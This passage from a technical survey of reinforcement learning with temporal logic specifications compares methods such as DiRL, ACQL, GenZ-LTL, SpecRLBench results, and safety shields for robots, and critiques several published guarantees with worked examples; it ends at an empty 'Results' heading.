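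They use soft labels, which treat a proposition g(s) > 0 as true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))). With distances in centimetres, a robot 2 cm outside the shelf area is "at the shelf" with probability 0.12. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The probabilities and the reward therefore change smoothly with the robot's actions.

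Bozkurt and colleagues also state a bound on the difference between the exact and soft returns, but their proof includes only the chance of misreading every proposition at once, when misreading one can be enough to change the return. Suppose the task is G ¬c, the robot never enters c, and the soft label gives c a probability of 0.01 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states, the soft return is more than a third below the exact one, but the stated bound is about 0.01 if the formula's vocabulary contains two propositions.

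The gradient methods learned much faster, measured in simulator steps. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated one-legged robot, they reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps, where the return is a proxy for the probability of satisfying the formula. PPO needed the full 100 million steps on the one-legged robot, and SAC learned nothing useful on the cart in any of its five runs. On two more complex walking robots, PPO's policies were still suboptimal after 100 million steps. However, a step takes longer when it also computes gradients.

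#### What the methods need to know

TGPO and the STL reward machine only need to run the simulator and observe the result, whereas the gradient methods need the simulator's derivatives, which must match how the robot really moves. In tests by Meng and colleagues, a method that followed robustness gradients did well on a robot arm, did much worse on the quadrotor and failed completely on the four-legged robot. They suspect that the simulator's approximate gradients differed from the robot's true dynamics, which are not differentiable.

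The labels must also vary smoothly, as a distance does but "the light is red" usually does not. Bozkurt and colleagues say that gradients through a whole trajectory become unreliable beyond about 100 steps. An automaton lets the learner cut the trajectory into short segments and estimate the value of the rest, which a score that depends on the full history does not allow. The 100-step limit depends on the dynamics, however, since the gradient method tested by Meng and colleagues kept its success rate over 1,000 steps on the simple moving point.

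### A graded signal or an exact one

If a policy always produces the same run, a positive score means success and a negative score means failure, so robustness never ranks a failing policy above a successful one. With random outcomes it can. Compare two policies for the shelf task:

- The careful policy always scores 0.1. Its expected robustness is 0.1 and its probability of satisfying the formula is 1.
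- The bold policy scores 0.8 in 60% of runs and −0.3 in the rest. Its expected robustness is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36, and its probability of satisfying the formula is 0.6.

A learner that maximises expected robustness selects the bold policy, and would do so even if that policy succeeded in only 37% of runs. Large margins in some runs compensate for violations in others, which is unacceptable if a violation means driving into a zone with people in it. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* maximises the probability of satisfaction and uses expected robustness only to evaluate policies. Zheng and colleagues maximise expected robustness, so their method does not directly optimise the success rates they report.

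A graded signal is still useful, but how much it helps depends on the algorithm. When the reward machine for STL used exact thresholds, satisfaction rates hardly changed and the margins were usually smaller. Bozkurt and colleagues likewise found that PPO and SAC performed no differently with soft LTL rewards than with exact ones. But the gradient methods did much worse with exact rewards and learned no reasonable policy for the two more complex walking robots.

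## Splitting long tasks into subgoals and generalising to new formulas

An automaton records progress and shows a route to the goal. For the warehouse task F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, the route has two legs, to the shelf and then to the dock, and the robot must stay out of the zone on both. A robot driving at random needed 10,000 runs on average to complete both legs. If it practises each leg separately, with the same 1% chance of success, it needs about 100 runs for a first success on each. It can also reuse the separate skills for formulas it has never trained on. The hard part is combining the skills, because skills that each work well on their own leg can perform badly on the whole task.

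### One policy per edge

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) turns the task into a graph whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks, each with its own safety condition. The specification language has four constructs: "achieve" a condition, do a task while "ensuring" a condition throughout, do two tasks in sequence, and do one task "or" another. The number of vertices grows only linearly with the length of the specification, but the language cannot express endless tasks such as the patrol, because a finite run must be enough to satisfy every specification.

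In their example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must go to the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The graph offers two routes, but no direct path leads from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The specification does not contain this fact about the building, so the learner has to discover it.

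Their algorithm, DiRL, trains a neural network policy for an edge e, estimates its probability of success P(e), and gives the edge the weight −log P(e). Probabilities along a route multiply, so these weights add, and the route with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the two policies for the route through the top-left room each succeed with probability 0.9, and those for the other route succeed with probabilities 0.99 and 0.05. The total weights are 0.21 and 3.01. A robot that took the easier first step would choose the second route and fail 95% of the time.

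DiRL finds the route with Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the shortest path found so far. Each time it reaches a new region, it runs the policies along that path to see where in the region the robot arrives. It then trains a policy for each outgoing edge, starting from those arrival states. The starting states matter because a policy trained only from the middle of the shelf area may fail if the robot always arrives at one end. Training in this order also avoids training policies for edges that the search never needs.

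The search can still discard the best plan. Suppose the warehouse robot must collect a scanner from station 1 or station 2, then visit the shelf, then the dock:

- Through station 1, it reaches the north end of the shelf with probability 0.95, and from there it reaches the dock with probability 0.6. The whole task succeeds with probability 0.57.
- Through station 2, it reaches the south end with probability 0.9, and from there it reaches the dock with probability 0.95. The whole task succeeds with probability 0.855.

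When the search processes the shelf, it keeps only the lowest-weight path there, through station 1, and trains the next policy from the north end. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that an edge's weight does not depend on the path taken to reach it, but here it does. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim only that DiRL aims to maximise a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification.

The experiments with DiRL used a simulated robot moving through rooms and a simulated arm handling a block. The number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly linearly with the size of the specification, while the baselines, two of which used reward machines, quickly got worse as specifications grew. DiRL assumes that the learner can restart the simulator from any state it has already visited, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

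### Reusable options

A policy for a subgoal, such as "go to the dock", can serve many specifications, while a policy for an edge belongs to only one. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a reusable skill an option. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) defines an option by the states in which it can start, a condition for ending it, and a policy that brings about that condition.

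*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one option per subgoal and uses a planner to choose among them. It first splits the formula into a liveness part, which becomes a finite automaton, and a safety part, which becomes a penalty for breaking rules. It also allows for events outside the robot's control. In the paper's example, a parent must buy groceries, collect a child and drive home without driving into a lake, but need not collect the child if the other parent phones and offers to do it.

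After training, each option has an expected total reward R_p(s) for reaching subgoal p from state s. The planner then computes values for every pair of automaton state f and robot state s. Without events or discounting, the calculation is

Q(f, s, p) = w(f) R_p(s) + V(f′, s_p), with V(f, s) = max over p of Q(f, s, p),

where w(f) is a weight for the automaton state, s_p is the place where p is true, and f′ is the automaton state after the robot arrives there. Repeating this update until the values settle is called value iteration.

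Suppose the robot must visit the shelf and the dock in either order and finish at the charger, with a penalty of 1 per metre. The shelf is 4 m from the robot, the dock is 6 m from it, and they are 8 m apart. The charger is 2 m from the shelf and 9 m from the dock. Going to the shelf first gives a tour of 4 + 8 + 9 = 21 m, while going to the dock first gives 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 m. Value iteration finds the shorter tour because V(f′, s_p) includes the penalties for all later travel. For a new task with the same subgoals, only planning has to be rerun. Araki and colleagues report that this takes 10 to 50 updates and no new samples from the environment.

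The result is provably hierarchically optimal, meaning that no other way of choosing among the same options is better. It is optimal overall only if the robot observes everything relevant, each option always reaches its subgoal, and each subgoal corresponds to a single state.

The single-state condition removes the problem of where the robot arrives. Suppose instead that the shelf is an aisle 10 m long. Its near end is 5 m from the robot and 20 m from the dock, and its far end is 12 m from the robot and 10 m from the dock. An option that only has to reach the shelf stops at the near end, so the whole journey is 25 m, although going via the far end would take 22 m. The journey is longer than necessary even though each leg is as short as possible, and the planner cannot correct this because no option leads to the far end.

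Treating safety as a penalty can make the best option unsafe. If crossing zone c carries a penalty of 1,000 and the detour carries one of 1,200, the best option crosses the zone. The options also follow the same rules throughout the task, so they suit G ¬c (always avoid c) better than a rule that applies only until the robot reaches the shelf.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can learn to reach every subgoal. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, combine such a policy with safety rules that can change from one stage of the task to the next. Their algorithm, ACQL, gets both the subgoals and the rules from a deterministic Büchi automaton:

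- It finds the automaton states from which no accepting state is reachable. In the warehouse automaton, this is only the "failed" state.
- For every other state, it negates the conditions on transitions into those dead ends. The result is the safety condition for that stage.
- It treats the conditions on the remaining outgoing transitions as ways to make progress, and picks out the propositions that describe places to reach. These are the current subgoals.

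One example is the task "reach g₁ or g₂ without entering region u, then reach g₃". In the first stage, the subgoals are g₁ and g₂ and the safety condition is "not in u". In the second, the only subgoal is g₃ and there is no safety condition, so the robot may cross u. The learner observes the robot's state, the automaton's state and the list of current subgoals.

#### Learning from failed attempts

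The task reward is 1 in accepting automaton states and 0 elsewhere, so early training would produce almost no reward. ACQL therefore uses hindsight experience replay. Suppose the robot sets out for the shelf but ends up at the loading bay. The run is still a good example of how to reach the loading bay, so the algorithm replaces a subgoal in the record with the place the robot reached, and changes the reward to 1 for the steps near that place and 0 for the rest.

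Counterfactual experience also reuses a run, but it changes the automaton's state and keeps the same goal. It cannot help a robot that never reaches any subgoal, whereas relabelling gives a successful example from every run. But relabelling requires goals that the algorithm can swap, such as positions. Manganaris and colleagues also had to place the subgoals at random during training to keep learning stable.

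#### A constraint on the worst moment

Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps the expected total of safety violations below a limit. The learner then has to predict how long the robot would stay in the forbidden zone, even though a single entry breaks the rule. ACQL instead predicts the lowest future safety margin. The margin c is the robustness of the current safety condition, and it is negative when the condition is violated. A run with margins 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 is therefore unsafe, because its minimum is −0.1.

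The algorithm trains one network to estimate the task's value and another, Q_c, to estimate the minimum margin. The policy picks the action with the highest task value among those with Q_c above 0, or the safest action if none qualifies. The training target for Q_c is

γ_c min(c, Q_c′) + (1 − γ_c) c,

where Q_c′ is the estimate at the next step and γ_c rises towards 1 during training.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, the estimates converge to their optimal values. They conclude that the final policy never violates the safety condition if that is possible. This holds when the outcome of each action is certain, but it can fail otherwise because the constraint applies to the expected minimum margin, which is an average. Suppose an action leaves a minimum margin of 0.5 in 90% of cases and −0.5 in the rest. The expected minimum is 0.4, so the policy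 may choose this action even though it violates the safety condition 10% of the time.

In the experiments, γ_c also stopped at 0.98, which limits how far ahead the network can detect danger. If the margin stays at 0.5 and then drops to −0.5 after 35 decisions, Q_c for the first decision is 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.98³⁵) ≈ 0.007, which counts as safe. This is harmless if the robot can still turn away when the danger gets closer, but a heavy vehicle on a slope might not be able to.

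#### Results in simulation

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They trained each policy for 5 million interactions and averaged the results over five training runs. The baselines were logical options, which trained each option for 5 million interactions, and a reward machine with counterfactual experience and reward shaping. The obstacles existed only in the formula, so nothing physically stopped a robot from moving through them. The table gives success rates, shown for logical options as a range across the three robots.

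| Task | ACQL, point mass | ACQL, quadcopter | ACQL, four-legged | Logical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 91.2–98.8% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 76.2–100% |
| One goal, with a forbidden region | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 0–15.0% |
| Two goals, region forbidden until the first | 60.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Endless loop, with a forbidden region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 0% |

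Logical options did about as well as ACQL on tasks without safety rules but failed almost completely on tasks with them, despite a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. The reward machine stayed below 4% on every task except one point-mass task, where it reached 61.3%.

ACQL did worst on the endless loop with two of the three robots. A run counted as a success on that task if the robot completed one loop within 1,000 steps and was never unsafe, which is a low standard for a task that requires infinitely many loops. With the point mass, ACQL did slightly worse on the temporary rule than on the loop. The mean success rate of 60.0% and standard deviation of 54.8 on the temporary rule match three perfect training runs and two complete failures, so training was unreliable in a way the mean alone does not show.

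The four-legged robot chose among four pretrained walking policies, one for each compass direction. The 5 million interactions exclude the 50 million it took to train those policies.

Manganaris and colleagues also tested the method without two of its parts. Without relabelling, average success on the four finite tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When they replaced the minimum margin with the usual sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even though they tried four cost limits and kept the best.

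#### The cabinet test

They also trained a policy for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, to reach three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. At each step, the policy moved the arm's tip in one of six directions. It succeeded in all 16 test runs in a simulator that matched the cabinet's geometry exactly, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The same policy then ran successfully on the real arm, but the paper doesn't report the number of real trials. The test therefore shows that the policy can transfer to a real arm when the simulator matches its surroundings, but not how often it would fail.

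ACQL does not plan beyond the current subgoals. When either of two goals is acceptable, it takes the higher of their values and heads for the one easier to reach, even if the next goal lies beside the other. Manganaris and colleagues name this as a limitation. Another is that deterministic Büchi automata cannot express tasks such as FG a.

### How a policy takes in a formula it has never seen

DiRL and ACQL train for one formula at a time, and logical options need a short round of planning for each new formula. Other methods train a single policy on many formulas and give it the current formula as an input. The policy can then attempt a new formula without further training, which is called zero-shot generalisation. How well this works depends on how the method represents the formula.

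After each step, LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula as what remains to be done, a procedure called progression. Once the robot has reached the shelf, for example, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c becomes F b ∧ G ¬c. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, then encodes the new formula's syntax tree. Progression discards how the robot completed the earlier parts. Brindise and colleagues object that a list of what remains to be done hides details that would be useful for exploring different solutions, such as which of two keys a robot collected first. The robot does not need these details to finish the task. The syntax tree also preserves the formula's wording, which is irrelevant to the task. F a and ¬G ¬a mean the same but have different trees, so the network has to learn that they call for the same behaviour.

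RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2024) encode automata rather than formulas, so the policy receives the same input for two differently worded formulas with the same automaton. The method first trains an encoder on combinations of finite automata, then trains a policy on the encoder's output. Because these automata accept only finite runs, they can't express tasks that never end, such as patrolling forever.

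Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* (2024) gives the policy one path through the automaton, as a sequence of subgoals with something to reach and something to avoid at each stage. The policy can prepare for later stages, but it does not see the alternative paths. GenZ-LTL, which *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduces, discards even more and shows the policy only the current subgoal. At the start of the warehouse task, the four policies receive the following:

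| Method | What the policy receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The tree of F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | How the robot completed earlier parts |
| RAD-embeddings | An encoding of the automaton | The wording of the formula |
| DeepLTL | "Reach a, avoid c", then "reach b, avoid c" | Other paths through the automaton |
| GenZ-LTL | "Reach a, avoid c" | Everything after a |

GenZ-LTL's policy receives only the current subgoal, which is an advantage on unfamiliar formulas. DeepLTL trains on random sequences up to a certain length, so a longer sequence is a new kind of input. A single subgoal looks the same whether two or twenty more follow it. *One Subgoal at a Time* argues that the method therefore avoids the problem of unfamiliar sequences and extends naturally to endless tasks. The disadvantage, as in the example of the long aisle, is that the policy's input leaves out the dock,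 so nothing steers the robot to the far end of the shelf.

In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) return to encoding the whole formula as a graph. They argue that an encoder becomes unstable when it learns only from the errors of the robot's controller, and they train theirs directly on rewards. They report success rates 15% to 45% higher on unseen manipulation tasks. Their method accepts only co-safe LTL, which excludes both the patrol and G ¬c.

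### SpecRLBench

Guo and colleagues released SpecRLBench in April 2026 to compare such methods under the same conditions. It has 19 variants of three basic environments. In Letter, a robot moves on a grid with 12 letters, each in two places. In Zone, a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot moves among coloured regions and senses them with a laser or camera. In Arm, a seven-joint arm reaches for coloured regions in space. The navigation environments place the letters or regions at random in every episode. Some variants have moving regions, a restricted view or several robots.

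GCRL-LTL (Qiu and colleagues, 2023) searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals and gives them to a goal-conditioned policy. Guo, Işik, Ahmad and Li benchmarked it against LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, using each method's official code, the same policy and value network sizes, and 15 million training interactions per method. GenZ-LTL came first in nearly every test, but the same four researchers built it. There is no sign in the set-up of unfair treatment, but no independent group has chosen the tasks or tuned the competing methods.

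#### Unseen formulas

The benchmark separates formulas like those used in training from unseen ones, which are also longer. In Zone, the familiar formulas require visits to two or three regions, 2.6 on average, and the unseen ones require five. Even a policy that interpreted every formula correctly would succeed less often with five visits than with three, because it would have more chances to fail. If each visit succeeded independently with the same probability, a success rate of p on the familiar formulas would become p^(5/2.6) on the unseen ones. The fourth column gives this rough estimate for comparison with the measured results.

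| Method, in Zone | Success, familiar | Success, unseen | Expected from length alone | Violations, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 72% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% | 1% |

LTL2Action does far worse than length would explain, so its encoding of the syntax tree does seem to work poorly on unfamiliar formulas. RAD-embeddings also fall short of the estimate, but 16% of their runs timed out without success or violation, and the time limit hurts slower policies more. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL match the estimate closely, so their drop on unseen formulas may have little to do with the formulas being new.

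The results do not prove that seeing only the current subgoal is the best design, because GenZ-LTL is also the only one of the five methods that models safety as an explicit constraint. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL use a threshold to rule out risky moves, and Guo and colleagues point out that the right threshold may vary from formula to formula. Testing DeepLTL with GenZ-LTL's safety constraint would show how much each difference contributes.

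A separate test in Letter varied the number of stages from 2 to 10. Success fell as stages were added for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL. When the formulas also required the robot to avoid more and more letters, GenZ-LTL's success fell too, although it still had the fewest violations. In those tests every method took longer routes than the shortest possible, as one would expect of policies that plan poorly across subgoals.

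#### Endless tasks and several robots

Only three of the methods took part in the tests of endless tasks. These are the shares of episodes in Zone in which the robot entered a forbidden region:

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each visit to one region requires a later visit to another | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Visit two regions again and again | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Settle in one region | 23% | 17% | 4% |

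Even GenZ-LTL's violation rate is high for a rule that is supposed to hold forever. If 4% of episodes contain a violation and the risk stays constant over time, about a third of runs ten times as long would contain one.

In tests with two robots, Guo and colleagues gave each robot a copy of a policy trained on a single robot. A central coordinator followed the shortest path through the automaton and assigned each robot its next subgoal. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when the robots had separate tasks and in 69% when they had to meet in the same region. The corresponding rates were 63% and 51% for DeepLTL and 60% and 44% for GCRL-LTL. The tests ignored collisions between the robots. The policies also cannot handle a task in which one robot must wait for another, because neither robot has information about the other's progress.

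#### How much the coloured regions leave out

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are relatively abstract. The simulator computes every label exactly from positions or contacts, and the unseen formulas use the same colours as propositions that the training formulas did. The arm only has to reach or avoid regions, not grasp or place objects. They justify this by saying that the benchmark is meant to test temporal logic, and that a gripper has to reach an object before it can grasp it. Performance already fell when they replaced the point robot with a car or a four-legged robot, laser readings with camera images, or fixed regions with moving ones.

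Coloured regions are also unusually easy subgoals to complete in sequence. Entering a blue region changes nothing but the robot's position, so a policy based only on the current subgoal risks little more than a longer route. In manipulation, how the robot completes one step can determine whether the next is possible. For example, a robot that picks up a mug by the rim has achieved "holding the mug" but may be unable to hang it on a hook by its handle. GenZ-LTL's success on coloured regions is therefore weak evidence that a robot can ignore later subgoals when it handles objects.

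## Unknown dynamics: learned models, shields and verified programs

Proving that a robot will stay out of zone c requires knowing how the robot responds to its commands. Online learning is useful because it does not need that knowledge. A method that guarantees safety during online learning must therefore get some facts about the dynamics from elsewhere, though it may need only a few. For example, an upper limit on the robot's stopping distance can be enough to keep it out of a zone, without a model of its motors or tyres.

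The main difference between the available methods is which facts they need:

| Method | What it needs | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | A description that includes everything the surroundings could do | No violation, from the first training step |
| Shield on learned probabilities | Samples of every action in every state | A limit on the risk, at a chosen confidence level |
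| Shield with a given backup controller | A controller that keeps the robot inside a known safe region | A limit on the risk, if the learned model's error estimates are right |
| Shield with a learned backup policy | Exact probabilities, or many visits to every state and action | A limit on the risk, from the start or after enough data |
| Planning on a learned model | Recorded transitions | Nothing by itself |
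| Barrier function or verified program | A model accurate enough for the proof | No violation in that model |

### The classical shield

A shield blocks or replaces actions that could violate a safety specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one before training begins. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save heating energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The construction has four steps:

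1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton that enters an error state when a run violates the formula.
2. Write an abstraction, a second automaton that describes how the surroundings may respond to each action. It needs no probabilities and may allow events that never happen, but it must not exclude anything that can happen.
3. Combine the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the controller picks an action. An algorithm finds the winning region, the set of game states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever.
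4. In each state, permit exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, which is already too much. A monitor that reacted only at 99 litres would act too late to prevent this.

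The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check the learner's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run violates the formula, however slowly the learner converges. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The proofs do not depend on the learning algorithm, so the learner can be a neural network.

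Both results depend on the abstraction. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The construction also counts the game as won once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, and the shield then permits every action. A designer can allow for more events in the abstraction, but the shield then blocks more actions. For example, if the abstraction allows a person to step in front of a warehouse robot at any moment, the shield may not let the robot move at all.

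### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however small the chance. A designer may prefer to cap the probability of a violation over the whole run. Blocking only the actions that look risky on their own does not enforce this cap, because small risks accumulate.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cap of this kind forces a compromise. In a warehouse version of the paper's example, each job sends the robot to the north or south hall, with probability 1/2 each. Each hall has a safe detour and a shortcut that always crosses zone c, and the cap is 0.5. A policy may take the shortcut in one hall but not in both.

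Suppose the robot is in the north hall and chooses the shortcut. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in the south hall, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a safe policy that takes it only in the north hall. If it permits the shortcut in both halls, a policy that always takes it enters c every time. Heck and colleagues prove that for every cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both enforce the cap and avoid interfering with any safe policy. The classical shield does both when the cap is 0.

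They offer several compromises, all of which require the exact transition probabilities. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the branches the robot did not take. It enforces the cap, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best case and blocks little, but the total risk can exceed the cap.

Another shield starts with only the safest actions and uses recorded runs to add others, checking each time that the worst policy it permits still meets the cap. It can also learn from its own runs, but only if it updates between episodes. If it updated after every step, it could permit the shortcut in whichever hall the robot reached.

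### Learned transition probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact transition probabilities with confidence intervals, estimated by sampling every action in every state of a simulator. The result is a robust MDP, in which each transition probability may take any value in its interval. The shield enforces the cap for the worst combination of values.

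#### A risk cap of 0.03

Suppose the cap is 0.03 and a warehouse robot may take a shortcut past zone c once, with no other risk in the run. The robot enters c in 7 of 285 simulated attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the risk of 0.01 to 0.05. The shield blocks the shortcut because the upper end exceeds the cap. After 35 entries in 2,400 attempts, the interval is 0.01 to 0.02, and the shield permits the shortcut.

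A shield that used the observed frequency, 7/285 ≈ 0.025, would have permitted the shortcut at once. That would have been right here, but the observed frequency can understate the true risk. If the true risk were 0.04, 285 attempts would still give a frequency below 0.03 about one time in five.

All the intervals must hold at once, so each one needs a higher confidence than the overall target. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. This requires about four times as many samples as an interval of the same width at 95%.

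#### Risk budgets

The shield keeps a violation budget y, the largest probability of a violation that it still allows. The learner chooses an action and also a budget v(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield permits the choice if

max over P of Σ P(s′) v(s′) ≤ y,

where P ranges over all the transition probabilities that fit the intervals. Each v(s′) must also be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the risk that remains from s′ if the robot acts as safely as possible. A state that violates the formula has β = 1. In the shortcut example, the worst case uses 0.02 of the 0.03, so the robot can keep a budget of about 0.01 for the rest of the run.

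The budgets also solve the problem of the two halls. The robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before it reaches a hall, it can assign a budget of 1 to either hall and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5. The impossibility result of Heck and colleagues does not apply here because it concerns shields that observe only the chosen actions.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the cap for all probabilities in the intervals. The intervals contain the true values with the chosen confidence, so the policy meets the cap in the true MDP with at least that confidence. They also prove that if the shield observes the full state, then for every policy that is safe throughout the intervals, it permits one with nearly the same return. The difference in return approaches zero as β approaches the exact worst-case risk. As the intervals shrink, the best permitted policy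 also approaches the best safe policy for the true MDP.

#### Tests and requirements

They compared the method with a shield built on observed frequencies, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The frequency-based shield often missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shield met it, but earned less reward when data were scarce. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the target. The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes in each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 6% at 95% confidence.

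No number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or know their minimum probability, as with the PAC guarantees for long-run tasks. The data must also include accidents. In the shortcut example, the robot entered c 35 times before the shield could approve the shortcut. These accidents are harmless in a simulator, but the resulting guarantee holds in the real warehouse only if the simulator's transition probabilities match the warehouse's.

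### Recovery with a Gaussian process model

A real robot has continuous states, so it cannot try every action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics. This regression method returns a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty, which is larger far from the data.

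The method starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the robot never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. The learned policy may leave this region if the backup controller could bring the robot back. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the next state if the robot takes the learned policy's action.
2. It predicts further steps under the backup controller, up to a fixed horizon. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states.
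3. It permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Each step has a risk allowance ε_t. If the robot starts in the invariant set and the checks are correct, the probability of a violation during the run is at most the sum of the allowances. With ε_t = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that sum is 0.1, so the robot stays safe with probability at least 0.9.

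The proof that the checks are correct assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly, that the model's error estimates are reliable, and that the predicted states closely follow a normal distribution. The size of the ellipsoids also needs correcting. Goodall and Belardinelli take their radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for ε_t = 0.0001. This is right for a single straight boundary, but with two state variables an ellipse of that radius misses the true state with probability 0.001, ten times the allowed value. Larger ellipsoids would fix this but would make the shield intervene more often.

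Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten control tasks, with five training runs per task. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's error estimates were accurate. By the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations in any task, although the learned policies were still unsafe without the shield. Safety sometimes came with much lower reward. In a cart-pole task that rewarded a target speed, the shielded policy had a return of 30.7. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits expected violations, had a return of 152.0 and was safe in 98% of runs. It had no backup controller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield.

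The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action instead of the learned policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this kind of limit to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. Both usually come from some knowledge of the dynamics. For Hopper, they computed the controller from a linear approximation of the simulator. The method therefore needs a model good enough to find a region where the robot is safe, but not a full model of the robot.

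### RECREG and learned backup policies

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also learns the backup policy. It handles regular safety properties, those whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. One example, from the Atari game Seaquest, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states counts the steps.

RECREG works on the product of the environment and the automaton. It trains one policy to maximise reward and a second, the backup policy, to minimise the probability of ever reaching an error state. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the step's allowance ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. Blocked actions receive a value of zero in training, so the first policy learns to avoid them.

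The method has three modes:

- The exact mode uses known transition probabilities and computes the risk directly.
- The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from visit counts.
- The model-free mode learns the risk itself, in much the same way as Q-learning learns a value.

#### The guarantees

The main theorem states that the shielded policy's risk is at most ε if the backup policy's own risk from the starting state is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε. These conditions are not sufficient, because the two risks can add up. For example, suppose that ε = 0.1 and the robot must first pass a doorway where it enters zone c with probability 0.09 whatever it does. It then passes a series of corners whose allowances total 0.09, and cutting each corner uses almost the whole allowance for that step. Both conditions hold, but a policy that cuts every corner enters c with a probability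 of about 0.17. A correct limit is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, so the designer can restore the guarantee by choosing smaller allowances.

The two learning modes also assume that if an action is too risky, the risk becomes apparent within some number of steps, H*. This number depends on the unknown dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the value used for it until the policy is as safe as required.

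In the model-based mode, the checks are provably reliable with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state enough times. The required number of tries grows with (H*/ε_t)² times the number of states. If a cap of 0.03 is divided equally over 100 steps, ε_t is 0.0003. With H* = 20 and 100 states, the formula gives more than 400 billion tries of each action in each state, before including a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. The model-free mode's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. In both modes, the learner can violate the property while gathering data.

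#### Results

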